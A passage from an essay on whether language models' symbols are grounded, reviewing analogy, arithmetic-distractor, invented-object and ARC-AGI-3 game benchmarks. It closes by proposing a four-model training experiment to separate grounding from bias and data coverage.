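Letter puzzles led to a similar dispute. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, the usual answer for *ijkl* is *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and GPT models such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet printed in the question. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did worse.

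Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models had trouble counting along an unfamiliar list, which is different from failing to see the analogy. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, and it did about as well as people. If they are right, scores recovered because the model had gained a better way to manipulate symbols, without anyone having to connect the letters to anything.

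The test closest to the argument's prediction adds an irrelevant fact to a problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with school arithmetic. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding a clause like this lowered the tested models' accuracy by up to 65%.

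A model that answers 185 has subtracted the five small kiwis, although their size is irrelevant and a person who pictures them can see that they still count. This mistake could come from a lack of grounding, but it could also come from the way school problems are written. They rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, and "but five of them" is often followed by a subtraction. A learner with only those problems to go on could easily acquire a bias towards using every number. A child who has handled plenty of fruit might make the same mistake in a test.

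All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The designs are still useful because each compares two versions of a task that differ in a known way.

### An invented object

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to test grounding directly with an invented word. The prompt describes a "kluben", an unknown object that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model has to imagine a story with a kluben in it, say what inner traits the kluben would have if it had emotions, and explain how the kluben's warmth relates to its absorption of light.

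A second prompt has the model act as a city guide. It lists ten facts, including that a building might collapse, trains are delayed and mimosa is in bloom, and the model has to say which ones matter for a route to the library. In the scenario, a path near the café then closes, and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

Oka gave both prompts to thirteen models or versions of models, five times each. ChatGPT 4o marked the answers out of 60. These are the average scores of the six that did best on the kluben:

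| Model | Kluben | City guide |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 53.4 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50.2 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.4 | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 46.0 | 28.0 |

Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to deal with both problems. The kluben scores only weakly support this. The questions about stories and emotions have no right answers, and two of the six marking criteria were creativity and style. ChatGPT 4o was one of the models tested and also the only judge. Numbers replaced the models' names, but it may still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. No people took the test, so we don't know what a person would score. Phi 3 gave exactly the same answer in all five trials, so they provide no more evidence than one trial.

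The kluben is also only partly new, because the prompt defines it in familiar words, as Harnad does with the zebra. The question about light relies on a fact that anyone could learn from a book, that things that absorb light tend to warm up. A model can therefore do well by combining words it already uses correctly, so the test doesn't show whether those words are grounded.

The city guide has attracted less attention in discussions of grounding, but it is the better test because it includes a change that should alter the answer. A guide who chooses for relevant reasons should ignore the train delays while the visitor is walking to the library, then mention them once the visitor wants to take a train to the museum. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model, scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the kluben but far lower on the city guide, which suggests that writing fluently about an imaginary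 object and keeping track of what matters are separate abilities. However, the published score combines six criteria, and reporting how often each model mentioned the trains at the right moment would have been more informative.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in a new situation, whereas in the tests so far the model reads about one. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to try actions to find out what each one does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of these environments.

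According to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, the best score of any leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out the model's moves.

It would have been a mistake to conclude from these games in March that machines in general fail when nobody has told them the rules. The September score also doesn't establish that models' symbols became grounded over the summer. The leading models of March could already process images and use tools, and had already had reward-based training. If those things are enough to ground a model's symbols, then grounding isn't enough for success in these games. If they aren't enough, the later success may not have needed grounding.

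The harness also affects the score. On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its context during the game. The model and its training were the same in both runs, so any meaning its symbols had for it was also the same, and the 37-point difference must have another cause.

The improvement between March and September has at least three possible explanations. Training on tasks that involve acting and seeing the results may have connected the models' states more firmly to what they stand for. It may instead have given the models a better inductive bias, such as a tendency to try each action once and to treat a level counter as important. Third, the models may have been trained on similar environments. The foundation doesn't publish the environments it uses for these scores, but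 developers can train on other games of the same general type, so an environment that was a new kind in March could have been a new instance of a known kind by September.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of learning new rules, but its games, like peg solitaire, don't represent anything outside themselves. A model could therefore get a perfect score without grounding its words, such as by connecting "horse" to actual horses.

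### Telling the explanations apart

To separate grounding from bias and coverage, researchers would need to train models themselves, because they can't control what a commercial model has already seen. They could start with text from which they had removed every mention of some ordinary material, such as wax. They would then train four copies of the same model:

1. The first gets only the text.
2. The second also gets videos of people handling all sorts of objects, but nothing made of wax. Each video comes with words that match it.
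3. The third gets the same text and videos, but with the words and videos paired at random.
4. The fourth gets the text and a detailed written description of each video.

Afterwards, all four would learn the same few facts about wax, including that it softens when warm, and would have to decide where to store a box of candles. Each question should come in three versions: one with the shelf next to a heater that is on, one with the heater off, and one with the heater on again but the box a different colour. A model passes only if its answer changes with the heater and stays the same when the colour changes. This catches a model that always chooses the cold store, which would look sensible whenever the heater was on. People should answer the same questions for comparison.

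If all four models did equally well, the text alone would have been enough. The third model is there to test whether any benefit from the videos depends on pairing them with the right words, as Cangelosi's control networks did on a smaller scale. The most important comparison is between the second and the fourth. If the model with the videos did better only when the descriptions left out something important, the videos would have helped by providing more information. If it still did better when the descriptions contained everything needed to answer, that would be evidence that direct contact with things adds something that text can't.

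The researchers could measure coverage by repeating the experiment with half as many kinds of object and seeing how much each model's score fell. They could measure bias by using a different learning method on the same data. Harnad would probably also want a fifth model that controls a robot and picks up the objects itself.

The hard part would be making the written descriptions complete. A video of someone pressing a rubber ball shows how far the ball gives, but a person describing the scene might not mention it. If that detail mattered for the candles, the fourth model would fail for lack of information, and the researchers would have to add it and train the model again.
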